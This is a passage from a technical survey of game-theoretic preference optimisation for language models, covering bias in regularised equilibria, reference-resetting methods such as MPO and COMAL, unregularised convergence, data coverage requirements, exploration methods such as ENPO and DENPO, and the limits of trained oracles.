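Uniform sampling fails for language too, because almost every random sequence of tokens is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues restrict the response space to meaningful text and approximate uniform sampling by drawing from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. The resulting distribution is flatter but not uniform, and it changes as the policy trains. In the tabular setting with exact win rates, the equilibrium is still a fixed point under any sampling distribution, because the loss's gradient is zero there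 for every pair. But when both responses in a pair come from the current policy, rare responses receive much smaller updates than common ones, so a single learning rate no longer gives the same contraction for all of them.

Log-ratios are harder to bound for a network than for a tabular policy. The argument that gives B = 1/β assumes that every response receives its exact update. A network's probability for a response outside the training pairs can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and a squared loss on the observed pairs may not penalise this. Language models do meet two of the simpler conditions. The set of responses is finite once there is a maximum length, and a softmax gives each response some probability, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens.

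The practical version of Nash Mirror Prox relaxes the exact two-step scheme by training one policy with single gradient steps. It penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy and from a slowly moving average of its own past weights. This average replaces π_t in the optimisation problems above, and updating it more slowly brings the method closer to the implicit update. For each pair of responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, by an amount that falls to zero when the oracle has no preference between them.

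Tiapkin and colleagues tested this version on random preference games in which the policy has to generalise across contexts, so the table assumption no longer holds. After about 500 training steps, it was no better than online IPO. From about 1,000 steps onwards, a variant that updates the average more and more slowly had the smallest gap of any method tested, and its advantage grew with longer training. EGPO's two-step correction did not stabilise training in these games, even though its exact updates are identical to those of Nash Mirror Prox.

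## Final-policy guarantees for the original game

The methods in the previous section can bring a single final policy to the equilibrium of the regularised game. In the original game, where only win rates count, some opponents can still beat that policy more than half the time, because the penalty keeps it too close to the reference policy. Training can remove this bias by shrinking the penalty, moving the reference policy, or dropping the penalty. Below, π* is an equilibrium of the original game and π_β is the equilibrium of the regularised game with penalty β.

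### How large the bias is

Taking logarithms in the equation for the regularised equilibrium and averaging over the policy's own responses gives the win rate of any response against it:

P(y ≻ π_β) = 1/2 + β · [log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)].

The logarithm measures how much training has raised the log-probability of y, and the KL term is the average rise over the policy's own responses. A response therefore beats the policy if its log-probability has risen by more than this average, and the penalty stops training from raising it further. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the log-probability of A has risen by 0.26, compared with an average of 0.09, so A beats the policy 51.7% of the time. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the duality gap in the original game from 0.035 to 0.0075.

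No log-probability can exceed zero, so the gap is at most 2β times −log π_ref(y), where y is the least likely response under the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy over |Y| responses, this bound is 2β log|Y|. The bound is weak for long texts. If the reference policy gives some response a probability of e^(−200), the bound is uninformative unless β is below 1/400.

### Shrinking the penalty

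The simplest remedy is to choose β small enough for the bias not to matter. Zhou and colleagues prove such a result for EGPO, the method that takes a trial step before each real one. To reach a duality gap of ε in the original game, they start from a uniform reference policy and set

β = ε / (4 log|Y|).

The bias is then at most ε/2. EGPO converges linearly in the regularised game, so it can bring the remaining error below ε/2 as well. This takes about 1/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is not linear in the original game because β, which sets the speed of convergence, shrinks with ε.

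For three responses and ε = 0.1, this gives β = 0.023, and the theorem requires about 3,000 steps. For a million responses, it requires about 45 billion, mostly because EGPO's theorem allows only tiny step sizes when there are many responses. The larger step sizes that Tiapkin and colleagues allow for the same updates, also computed exactly, reduce the number of steps to about 3,400.

The same approach works for other methods with a final-policy guarantee, including Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether Nash-MD converges in the original game, because Munos and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the equilibrium in only one direction. One direction is enough here because, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of ε²/8 changes any win rate by at most ε/4, which adds at most ε/2 to the gap. Nash-MD's guaranteed rate is slower, however, and the bound requires about 12 million rounds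 for three responses and ε = 0.1.

A small penalty also increases the effect of noise. The theorem for the original game assumes exact win rates. With sampled win rates, EGPO's noise term would grow in proportion to 1/β. Keeping that term below ε²/8 for three responses and ε = 0.1 takes about 77,000 comparisons per response for each measurement. The developer must also choose ε in advance, since β depends on it.

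### Moving the reference

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang and colleagues) keeps β fixed. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same outer loop and lets the developer choose how to solve each game. Both draw on earlier work in game theory, including research behind an AI system that plays the board game Stratego.

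Let π_n be the reference policy in one round and π_{n+1} the equilibrium of that round's regularised game. The equilibrium equation becomes

log π_{n+1}(y) = log π_n(y) + P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/β + c,

where c is the same for every response. Averaging this over π_{n+1} and over π*, and subtracting one from the other, gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{n+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_n) − KL(π_{n+1} ‖ π_n) − [P(π* ≻ π_{n+1}) − 1/2] / β.

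Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, because π* wins at least half the time against every policy. So each round brings the solution closer to π*, unless the reference policy is already an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues prove this as a lemma, using a longer argument. The result holds for any β above zero, and Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty can therefore change during training and need not shrink.

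The equation also shows why the outer loop does not cycle. The new policy depends on win rates against itself, so each round is one implicit update in the original game, with step size 1/β. The inner loop approximates this update.

In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the first rounds go as follows:

| Policy | Shares of A, B, C | KL from the original equilibrium | Duality gap, original game |
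|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
| After round 1 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| After round 2 | 0.38, 0.09, 0.52 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| After round 3 | 0.31, 0.09, 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| After round 4 | 0.26, 0.11, 0.63 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| After round 6 | 0.26, 0.16, 0.58 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at the policy after round 1. Moving the reference cuts the KL divergence roughly in half each round. The duality gap changes less regularly and is larger after round 4 than after round 1. A developer who judged progress by the best opponent's win rate might wrongly conclude that moving the reference had failed.

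**Rates.** Within a round, both methods can converge linearly. MPO's inner update is the ordinary mirror descent step in different notation, and each step multiplies its error by 1/(1 + ηβ) if η is small enough. Across rounds, the theorems guarantee only eventual convergence. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence cannot converge to a value above zero, but not how quickly it falls. Zhou, Fazel and Du also describe MPO's guarantee as eventual convergence only in the EGPO paper. Their later paper with two others says that MPO reaches a gap of δ in about 1/δ² steps, but MPO's own theorems do not include this rate.

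The speed of convergence depends on the game and on β. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-response game, each round multiplies the KL divergence by 1/(1 + 0.0114/β²). This factor is 0.47 for β = 0.1 and 0.99 for β = 1. With β = 0.01, a single round removes over 99% of the divergence, but the inner loop takes much longer to solve each game.

It is hard to tell when a language model has reached a regularised equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues reset the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. Their convergence proof for this rule lets the number of steps per round go to infinity. They state a separate result for approximate solutions.

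Their implementation departs further from the theory. At each reset, it replaces both the reference and the opponent with the current policy, so training needs only one extra model. Between resets, the policy plays against this frozen opponent. The best reply to that opponent is exactly one step of plain self-play with step size 1/β, and resetting earlier gives a smaller step of the same kind. With exact optimisation, this version would therefore drift away from the equilibrium in a cyclic game. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the first round would raise the KL divergence from 0.143 to 0.42 instead of cutting it to 0.054. Wang and colleagues' language models still improved over several resets, as they could under plain self-play while bad responses remained.

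Liu and colleagues implement COMAL with INPO as the inner solver and the current policy as its own opponent, so their implementation is closer to the theory. They first test it on a cyclic game with three responses and preferences of 90%, 90% and 80%. Iterated DPO jumps between policies that each almost always give one response. Iterated IPO and SPPO circle the equilibrium. INPO converges to the regularised equilibrium, and only COMAL reaches the original game's equilibrium.

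They also fine-tune Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over about 60,000 instructions. After two passes they reset the reference policy. INPO with the same initial settings starts to decline after the fifth pass, while COMAL improves until the sixth. COMAL's best checkpoint wins 51.3% of the time against the best checkpoint from that version of INPO, and 55.2% against the best from a version with stronger regularisation.

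This is weak evidence for moving the reference. The test uses AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so a lead of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than one standard error. Liu and colleagues also cut the step size to a fifth at the reset, which could explain some of the added stability. The judge was the same preference model that supplied the training labels, which is suitable for testing optimisation but cannot show whether people would prefer the result.

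### Dropping the penalty

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original game and uses *optimistic multiplicative weights*. With exact steps, this is the same update as ONPO, but Chen and colleagues prove that the final policy converges under different conditions, which allow any step size below 1 and any number of equilibria, provided that at least one has full support.

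When there are several equilibria, the policy converges to the one closest to its starting point in KL divergence. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model therefore biases the final policy toward that model only in the choice between equilibria.

Convergence has two phases. During an initial *burn-in*, the policy may oscillate, and some responses may become very rare. The policy can then look close to equilibrium among its common responses even though a rare response would beat it. The rare response's probability grows exponentially, but the time it takes to become common is proportional to -log(p)/a, where p is its current probability and a is its advantage in win rate. After the burn-in, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks linearly.

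Both phases depend on p, the smallest probability the equilibrium assigns to any response. The bound on the burn-in grows with |Y|²/p⁶, and the guaranteed rate afterwards shrinks with p³. Since p cannot exceed 1/|Y|, the burn-in bound grows at least as fast as |Y|⁸ if the other factors stay fixed. The polynomial dependence on 1/p is a large improvement over an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues, where the dependence was exponential.

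The bounds are still very loose. For the three-response game with η = 1, the burn-in formula gives about 1.5 million rounds, before accounting for an unspecified constant. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, the KL divergence halves every 60 rounds. Chen and colleagues say they do not believe their bounds are tight. But some dependence on the game is unavoidable, because the final policy of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player, a result they cite from Cai and colleagues.

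**Full support is a restrictive assumption.** It fails if one response loses to all the others, because every equilibrium gives that response zero probability. It also fails if one response beats all the others, because the equilibrium then gives that response all the probability. The assumption therefore fails for a language model's full set of responses, because that set includes gibberish.

Even when restricted to good responses, the game may still lack a full-support equilibrium. With an even number of responses, one exists only if the preference probabilities satisfy an exact equation, which almost any small change would break. With an odd number n, if the margins between pairs are independent, random and equally likely to favour either side, the chance of a full-support equilibrium is 1 in 2^(n−1), which is 1 in 4 for three responses and about 1 in 1,000 for eleven.

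The algorithm may still work when the assumption fails. Wei and colleagues' result covers any game with a unique equilibrium, with or without full support, but with the exponential constants. Chen and colleagues object that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. Halpern and colleagues expect this only when exact ties occur. Such ties may be common in language, since an oracle might treat many paraphrases of an answer as identical.

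Chen and colleagues simulate random games with 10 or 100 responses, built mostly so that a full-support equilibrium exists. With a separate parameter for each of 10 responses, optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly in every game, while the regularised methods level off at a gap that depends on β. Optimistic multiplicative weights also does best with a small neural network and 100 responses. SPPO, MPO and ONPO fail to converge in these games, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the ten gradient steps they allowed for each inner problem may have been too few. Their own method takes single gradient steps, as EGPO does. They did not have the resources to test it on a language model.

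Linear convergence also depends on knowing the win rates. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies a broader class of games in which players see only the payoffs of the actions they sample. The error of its algorithm's final policy shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes 100 million.

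### Whether to remove the bias

Wang and colleagues argue that a regularised equilibrium fails to reflect true human preferences. Liu and colleagues similarly object that it loses the guarantee of winning at least half the time against every policy. Both groups treat the oracle as correct, but in practice it is often a trained model, and the regularisation penalty limits how far its mistakes can move the policy.

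Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, but the oracle prefers the longer one 51% of the time. Because of this one-percentage-point error, the equilibrium of the original game always gives the longer answer. With an evenly split reference policy and β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives it only 52.5% of the time.

Resetting the reference only delays this outcome. Each round multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 1.1, so after 50 rounds the policy gives it more than 99% of the time. With two responses, n rounds at penalty β produce exactly the same policy as one round at penalty β/n. Resetting the reference a few times and then stopping is therefore equivalent to using a weaker penalty.

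The penalty is also the only part of the game that discourages the policy from drifting away from fluent, varied text. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, iterated IPO, which has no penalty for diverging from the original model, improved fastest at first. After the first pass, its outputs grew rapidly longer and it fell behind the other methods. This is consistent with drift due to the missing penalty, but iterated IPO is also a form of plain self-play, so cycling could have contributed.

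Removing the bias therefore makes most sense when the comparisons come from the people whose preferences matter and are numerous enough to estimate win rates accurately. With a learned oracle, developers have reason to keep some penalty and to choose its strength based on how much they trust the oracle.

### The guarantees compared

The table lists the main theorems, all of which assume a separate parameter for each response. "Exact" means exact win rates and updates. The last column lists what a developer must keep besides the policy being trained.

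| Method | Equilibrium reached | Policy covered | Rate | Main assumptions | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, including SPPO and DNO | Original | Average | Gap shrinks as 1/√T | Exact | Every checkpoint, for deployment |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Gap shrinks as 1/T | Exact | Every checkpoint, for deployment |
| ONPO | Original | Final | Linear | Exact; unique equilibrium; η at most 1/8 | An auxiliary policy |
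| INPO | Regularised | Average | Gap shrinks as 1/√T | Exact; bounded log-ratios | Every checkpoint, for deployment |
| INPO | Regularised | Final | KL shrinks as 1/T | Exact; bounded log-ratios; shrinking steps | The reference and the previous policy |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Final | KL shrinks as 1/T | Exact; shrinking steps | The reference |
| EGPO, fixed β | Regularised | Final | Linear | Exact, or win-rate errors that average to zero, which leave a noise floor | The reference and a trial policy |
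| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularised | Final | Linear, for any number of responses | Exact, or very small errors for every response | The reference and a trial policy |
| EGPO, β = ε/(4 log\|Y\|) | Original, to within ε | Final | About 1/(ηε) steps | Exact; uniform reference and start | The reference and a trial policy |
| MPO | Original | Final | Linear within a round; no rate across rounds | Exact; each round solved fully | The latest reference |
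| COMAL with INPO | Original | Final | Linear within a round; no rate across rounds | As MPO; an equilibrium with the same support as the starting policy | The latest reference and the previous policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Final | Linear after a burn-in | Exact; an equilibrium with full support | A second policy |

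## What comparison data the methods need

Almost all the convergence guarantees so far assume that the preference function P is known and bound only the number of rounds needed to compute the equilibrium. In practice, P is unknown, and a developer has either a fixed dataset of labelled pairs or an oracle that labels new pairs, usually one at a time. The developer has to learn enough about P from these comparisons to find the equilibrium. An algorithm that would compute the equilibrium quickly if P were known can still fail if the data lack a comparison needed to identify it.

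### Why data on the equilibrium policy is not enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fixed dataset mainly needs to cover the policy the developer hopes to find. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that does nearly as well as any policy the dataset covers well, even if it covers other policies poorly. This is possible because a response's reward does not depend on the alternatives, whereas in a preference game a response's value depends on what can beat it.

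Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z. A policy that answers X half the time and Y half the time produced the dataset, so Z never appears. The labels show that X and Y tie. At least two games fit these data:

- In the *X game*, Z beats Y every time but loses to X 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy always answers X.
- In the *Y game*, Z beats X every time but loses to Y 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy always answers Y.

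In both games, half of the responses in the dataset are the equilibrium response, but the dataset looks the same in both, however large it is. A policy that always answers X is perfect in the X game and loses every time to Z in the Y game. An equal mixture of X and Y loses to Z 65% of the time in either game. The best hedge answers X, Y and Z with probabilities 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and in each game some opponent still beats it 58.6% of the time.

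Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct two games in which the data policy gives every response at least half of its equilibrium probability. Any algorithm, given any number of comparisons, has an expected duality gap of at least 1/16 in at least one of the games, even if it can assume that the true game is one of the two.

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for games with several players. In their setting each player has a hidden reward and gives Bradley-Terry labels, so the difficulty comes from having opponents, not from cyclic preferences. They also prove that a stronger condition, *unilateral coverage*, is sufficient. It requires the dataset to cover the equilibrium and every situation in which a single player departs from it.

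In a preference game, unilateral coverage means comparing the equilibrium policy's responses with every response an opponent might give. In the X game, the data must include comparisons of X with Y and of X with Z. Comparisons of Y with Z are unnecessary because X ties Y and beats Z, so no opponent can exploit X regardless of how Y compares with Z.

### Pessimism on a fixed dataset

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, turn a condition of this kind into a bound for the regularised game. Their offline algorithm has three steps:

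1. Fit a preference function P̂ to the dataset by maximum likelihood, choosing from a finite set 𝒫 of candidates that includes the true function.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the pairs in the dataset, come to at most log(|𝒫|/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over all opponents and all the candidates kept in step 2.

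The third step is an example of *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by the least favourable preferences consistent with the data. Solving the game for P̂ alone would favour policies that exploit errors in P̂. In the example above, with a negligible KL penalty and the X and Y games as the only candidates, the pessimistic policy is the 2/7, 2/7, 3/7 hedge. Pessimism limits the damage from missing comparisons but doesn't supply the information they would have provided.

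With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's score against its worst opponent in the regularised game falls short of one half by at most

4 √( 2C · log(|𝒫|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage coefficient. To find C, take any opponent and any candidate function. Average the difference between the candidate and P̂ over matches between the equilibrium policy and that opponent, and square it. Then divide by the mean squared difference on pairs like those in the dataset. C is the largest ratio that any choice of opponent and candidate gives. In the example C is infinite, because the candidates disagree about Z and the dataset never includes it.

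With a million candidate functions and δ = 5%, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 takes about 215,000 · C comparisons. Ye and colleagues expect C to be enormous for language models. They cite an RLHF run in which responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the initial model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma chat models, one of which supplied training data for the other.

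These figures measure how far apart the policies are, not C itself. C can stay moderate if the candidate functions generalise well, so that comparisons of some responses determine comparisons of others. The evidence therefore makes a useful guarantee unlikely but does not show that fixed data are useless.

**A stronger penalty.** The pessimistic step requires a search over every surviving preference function, which is impractical with neural networks. Huang and colleagues replace the search with ordinary regressions and a penalty that grows faster than KL. They fit one preference function by least squares and then run self-play against it, using mirror descent. To the KL penalty they add the chi-squared divergence,

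χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average over y from π_ref of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

The loss uses π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) instead of the logarithm alone. The extra term strongly penalizes raising the probability of a rare response by a large factor, and a fitted preference function is least reliable on rare responses. With β = 0.1, the combined penalty limits the factor to about 11, while KL alone can allow more than 20,000.

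The guarantee bounds the duality gap of the average policy in the original game. For any limit C on the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, the bound has two parts. The first, statistical part is proportional to C/√n, apart from logarithms and a term that more unlabelled responses can shrink. The second is the extra win rate an opponent gains by moving further than C from the reference policy. The data therefore do not have to cover every opponent, as long as some nearly optimal opponent stays close to the reference policy.

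In the theorem, the number of self-play rounds depends on the amount of data. With 60,000 labelled pairs, as many unlabelled pairs and the smallest constants allowed, the theorem requires 12,000 rounds, and its guarantee applies to the mixture of the policies from all of them. The language-model experiments by Huang and colleagues test only the Bradley-Terry version of the method.

Both of these offline methods estimate P explicitly. IPO doesn't estimate P, but on a fixed dataset it finds only the best response to the policy that produced the data.

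### How new comparisons help, and when they fail

An improved policy produces better responses for the oracle to compare, so new comparisons can fix poor coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for online DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, an exact oracle and policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features.

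Let C now be the worst coverage of the target policy by any policy in the starting region. In the worst case, a method that compares only the initial policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. Online DPO needs about C · log(1/ε), provided that each batch contains at least about C comparisons. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000C comparisons for the first method and 4.6C for online DPO. But even the first batch can be very large, because C can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the target.

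*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (June 2026) proves that INPO faces a similar obstacle in the preference game. The proof uses one prompt with three responses, called *strong*, *common* and *weak*. Strong always beats common, common always beats weak, and strong ties with weak. The reference policy gives strong and weak a probability of e^(−1/(4β)) each and gives common the rest. At β = 0.02, the reference policy gives strong a probability of about four in a million, while the regularised equilibrium gives it about 79%.

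INPO starts from the reference policy, so both responses in each pair are almost always common. The log-ratio in the loss is then zero whatever the policy, so the loss is constant and provides no gradient to update the policy. The next batch comes from the same distribution and is equally uninformative.

Over T + 1 batches of n pairs each, the chance of seeing any rare response is at most 4n(T + 1) · e^(−1/(4β)). A run therefore has at least an even chance of learning nothing with 33,000 pairs at β = 0.02, or with nine billion pairs at β = 0.01. Until a rare response appears, the duality gap in the regularised game stays at about 0.5, because an opponent that always answers strong wins almost every time and incurs a KL penalty of β · 1/(4β) = 1/4, for a score of about 0.75.

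This is a worst case in which the strong response becomes rarer as β shrinks. For a fixed reference policy, lowering β doesn't make a good response harder to find, but it lets the equilibrium rely on much rarer responses, because the equilibrium can multiply a response's reference probability by up to e^(1/β). A neural network may also raise the probability of a response it never sampled, because similar responses share weights. INPO's gains after three rounds at β = 1/600 suggest that real training doesn't get stuck this way, although they cannot show which good responses it missed.

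### ENPO: an explorer that looks for gaps in the data

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), from the same paper, adds an *explorer*, a second policy whose only job is to produce informative responses. Round t has three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** ENPO draws pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the latest explorer, and adds them to a growing store. It then estimates the win rate of every stored response against the current policy by having the oracle compare the response with fresh samples from that policy.
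2. **Update the policy.** The new policy minimises the win-rate loss over all stored pairs, with the estimates in place of exact win rates. A second term rewards it for giving high likelihood to fresh samples from the current policy.
3. **Choose the next explorer.** ENPO looks for a sampling policy whose responses would expose a large disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that is almost indistinguishable from it on the stored pairs.

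The likelihood term in step 2 penalises the new policy π for moving away from the current policy π_t, because −log π(y), averaged over responses from π_t, equals KL(π_t ‖ π) plus a constant. XPO, an earlier method for exploration with Bradley-Terry preferences, has a likelihood term with the opposite sign, which pushes the policy away from responses that the reference policy already gives.

Step 3 scores a candidate explorer π̃, paired with an alternative policy π, by a ratio. Let g(y) = log(π_new(y)/π(y)), where π_new is the policy from step 2. The score is

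(average of g over the fresh samples − average of g over π̃)² / (λ + sum over rounds of the average of (g(y) − g(y′))² on that round's stored pairs),

where the constant λ keeps the denominator above zero. In the example of the strong, common and weak responses, the stored pairs at first contain only the common response. The sum in the denominator is zero for every alternative policy. Candidate explorers that often give rare responses can make the numerator large, so the search favours them. ENPO can therefore reach the strong response without waiting for the current policy to produce it by chance. This depends on having a suitable explorer among the candidate policies.

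ENPO's regret in the regularised game grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, with no factor of e^(1/β), so the gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is finite and contains the exact mirror descent update, except very close to the equilibrium, and that log-probabilities differ between policies by at most a fixed amount. The bound also depends on a coefficient that measures how often new pairs can reveal disagreements that earlier pairs did not.

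Even without the exponential, the guarantee is impractical. At β = 0.1, with the coefficient and the other constants as small as the theorem allows, the bound on average regret takes more than ten trillion rounds to fall below one half. The published schedule also requires t²(t + 1) comparisons in round t, or about 26 million over the first hundred rounds. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* does not try to optimise the batch size and leaves reducing it to future work.

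Ye and colleagues earlier proposed an online algorithm that similarly splits the work between two policies. In each round, the main policy is the equilibrium for a preference function fitted to all the data so far. The second policy, the *enhancer*, is used to find opponents on which the preference functions still consistent with the data disagree most. This algorithm also avoids the exponential factor, but it requires an explicit estimate of P and an exact solver for the regularised game.

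The practical version replaces the solver with online IPO and the enhancer with the best of four samples from the main policy. This enhancer can only select responses that the main policy already produces. With the probabilities in the INPO example, four samples would almost never include the strong response.

In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with three rounds of this procedure beat one trained with offline IPO 78% of the time, as judged by the same preference model that supplied the training labels. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge, the win rate against GPT-4's own answers was 17.7% with the online method and 9.4% with offline IPO. The online method used more generated responses and comparisons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data.

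### The practical version, DENPO

Direct ENPO (DENPO) simplifies both parts of ENPO. For each prompt, it takes one response from the learner and one from the explorer and compares each with the same four responses from the current policy, for a total of eight comparisons. The policy update uses the resulting labels directly, together with the likelihood term.

The explorer is much simpler than the one in the theorem. DENPO checks which response in each stored pair gained more log-probability in the last update, marks it as the winner, and trains the explorer on these pairs with the DPO loss. This needs no further answers from the oracle. The objective that this loss approximates has the exact solution

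π̃(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · (π_t(y) / π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b),

where b is the strength of the explorer's KL penalty. If b is less than 1, the explorer goes further in the direction in which the policy has just moved, much like the momentum step of He and colleagues. DENPO uses the result only to generate responses and does not deploy it.

This extrapolation does not search for poorly covered opponents. If every stored response is the common one, the labels carry no information about the strong response, and the likelihood term pushes the policy further towards the common response. DENPO could therefore get stuck in the same example as INPO, and ENPO's guarantee does not cover DENPO. Its better benchmark scores at large step sizes, where INPO deteriorates, may come more from the brake than from exploration. Training two policies also raises the compute per round from about 7 GPU-hours for INPO to 16.

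### When greedy sampling is enough

Other recent work concludes that KL regularisation makes a separate explorer unnecessary. Two examples are *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and a 2026 analysis by Lee and colleagues of a structured family of preference functions. A greedy learner fits a preference function to all the comparisons so far, solves the regularised game for that function, and samples from the solution.

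The two lines of work use different standards of efficiency. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, the regret bounds for greedy sampling grow only with log T but keep a factor that is exponential in 1/β. If β is fixed, this factor is a constant, so a theorem about growth in T can ignore it. The ENPO paper counts a method as sample-efficient only if its bound has no such exponential factor.

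The equilibrium equation suggests why greedy sampling works. For any preference function, the regularised equilibrium gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. The learner therefore never stops sampling a response that the reference policy can produce, and it covers any other possible solution up to an exponential factor. e^(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Greedy sampling is a reasonable choice when the penalty is strong, but the guarantee is weak at the small penalties common in experiments.

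The algorithms also differ. The greedy methods estimate P and rely on a solver to find the equilibrium of the estimated game. INPO makes one policy update from its latest batch, and the exponential lower bound applies to that procedure.

Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) adds an explorer to the greedy approach. For each response from the main policy, the explorer picks the opposing response on which plausible preference functions disagree most. The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds then grows with log T and 1/β, without the exponential factor. The growth is logarithmic in T because the KL penalty makes the gap depend on squared errors in the fitted preference function. If that function is off by at most 0.01 on every pair, the gap at β = 0.1 is at most (4/0.1) · 0.01² = 0.004.

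| Method | Source of comparisons | Game | Estimates P explicitly | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Regularised | Yes, by maximum likelihood | Coverage of the equilibrium against every opponent; a search over preference functions |
| Iterative chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Original | Yes, by least squares | A near-best opponent close to the reference policy |
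| INPO | Current policy | Regularised | No | In the worst case, on the order of e^(1/(4β)) samples |
| Greedy sampling | Current policy | Regularised | Yes | An equilibrium solver; bounds exponential in 1/β |
| Online algorithm of Ye and colleagues | Current policy and enhancer | Regularised | Yes, by maximum likelihood | An equilibrium solver; a search for the enhancer |
| ENPO | Earlier policies and explorer | Regularised | No, only win rates of stored responses | A search for the explorer; very large batches |
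| BENPO | Current policy and explorer | Regularised | Yes, by maximum likelihood | An equilibrium solver; a search over responses |

### Who answers the comparisons

Three rounds of DENPO need 480,000 comparisons, with 20,000 prompts per round and eight comparisons per prompt. People could not supply them quickly enough, so a trained model serves as the oracle. Most experiments with these methods use a pairwise preference model, such as PairRM for SPPO, or a general language model, such as GPT-4-Turbo for practical DNO. The DENPO experiments use an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores each response separately.

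When such an oracle defines the game, the response with the highest score beats or ties every other response, so reward maximisation and the original game have the same solution. DENPO's experiments therefore test exploration and stability but not the advantage of general preferences.

These methods update the policy without a reward model, but in most pipelines a network fitted to a fixed set of labels still guides the policy. This network compares pairs of responses, and it may be more accurate than a reward model. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same data. The pairwise model judged 94.8% of a benchmark's reasoning comparisons correctly, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. In the other three categories, their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points.

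**Trained oracles also have limited coverage.** A trained oracle learned its preferences from a fixed dataset, so it has the offline problem described above. Querying it more reveals more about the network without adding information about people's preferences. Exploration may make the problem worse, because it favors unusual responses, on which the network's answers are least reliable. Exploration is fully useful only when people, or a judge that reliably stands in for them, answer the new comparisons.

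**Random errors are fairly harmless.** If an annotator answers at random in a fraction ρ of cases, every preference probability P becomes (1 − ρ)P + ρ/2. This shrinks all margins by the same factor, so the equilibrium of the original game doesn't change. The regularised equilibrium is exactly the one for the true preferences with a penalty of β/(1 − ρ). With 20% random answers, β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.125. The developer also needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ)² times as many comparisons to estimate the smaller margins, or 56% more in this case.

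Some language-model judges systematically favour the response they read first, which violates the assumption that order makes no difference. If the bias always raises the first response's probability of being preferred by the same amount, asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results removes it. Ye and colleagues instead shuffle the order of the responses in the judge's training data. Neither remedy removes a bias towards long answers, because that bias favours the same response in both positions.

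Repeated rounds give the policy more chances to exploit such errors, and Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. One response is to keep updating the judge with new labels on the latest policy's outputs. Ye and colleagues refit their preference model in every round on all the comparisons so far, but in their experiment another language model supplies the labels instead of people.

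## What reward models and preference games can each represent

Collecting more comparisons does not help if the fitted model cannot represent the preferences in them. A developer can fit a reward model and optimise a policy against it, fit a pairwise preference model and solve the game it defines, or train a policy directly towards the equilibrium. These three methods can produce different policies from the same comparisons.

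### One set of comparisons, three pipelines

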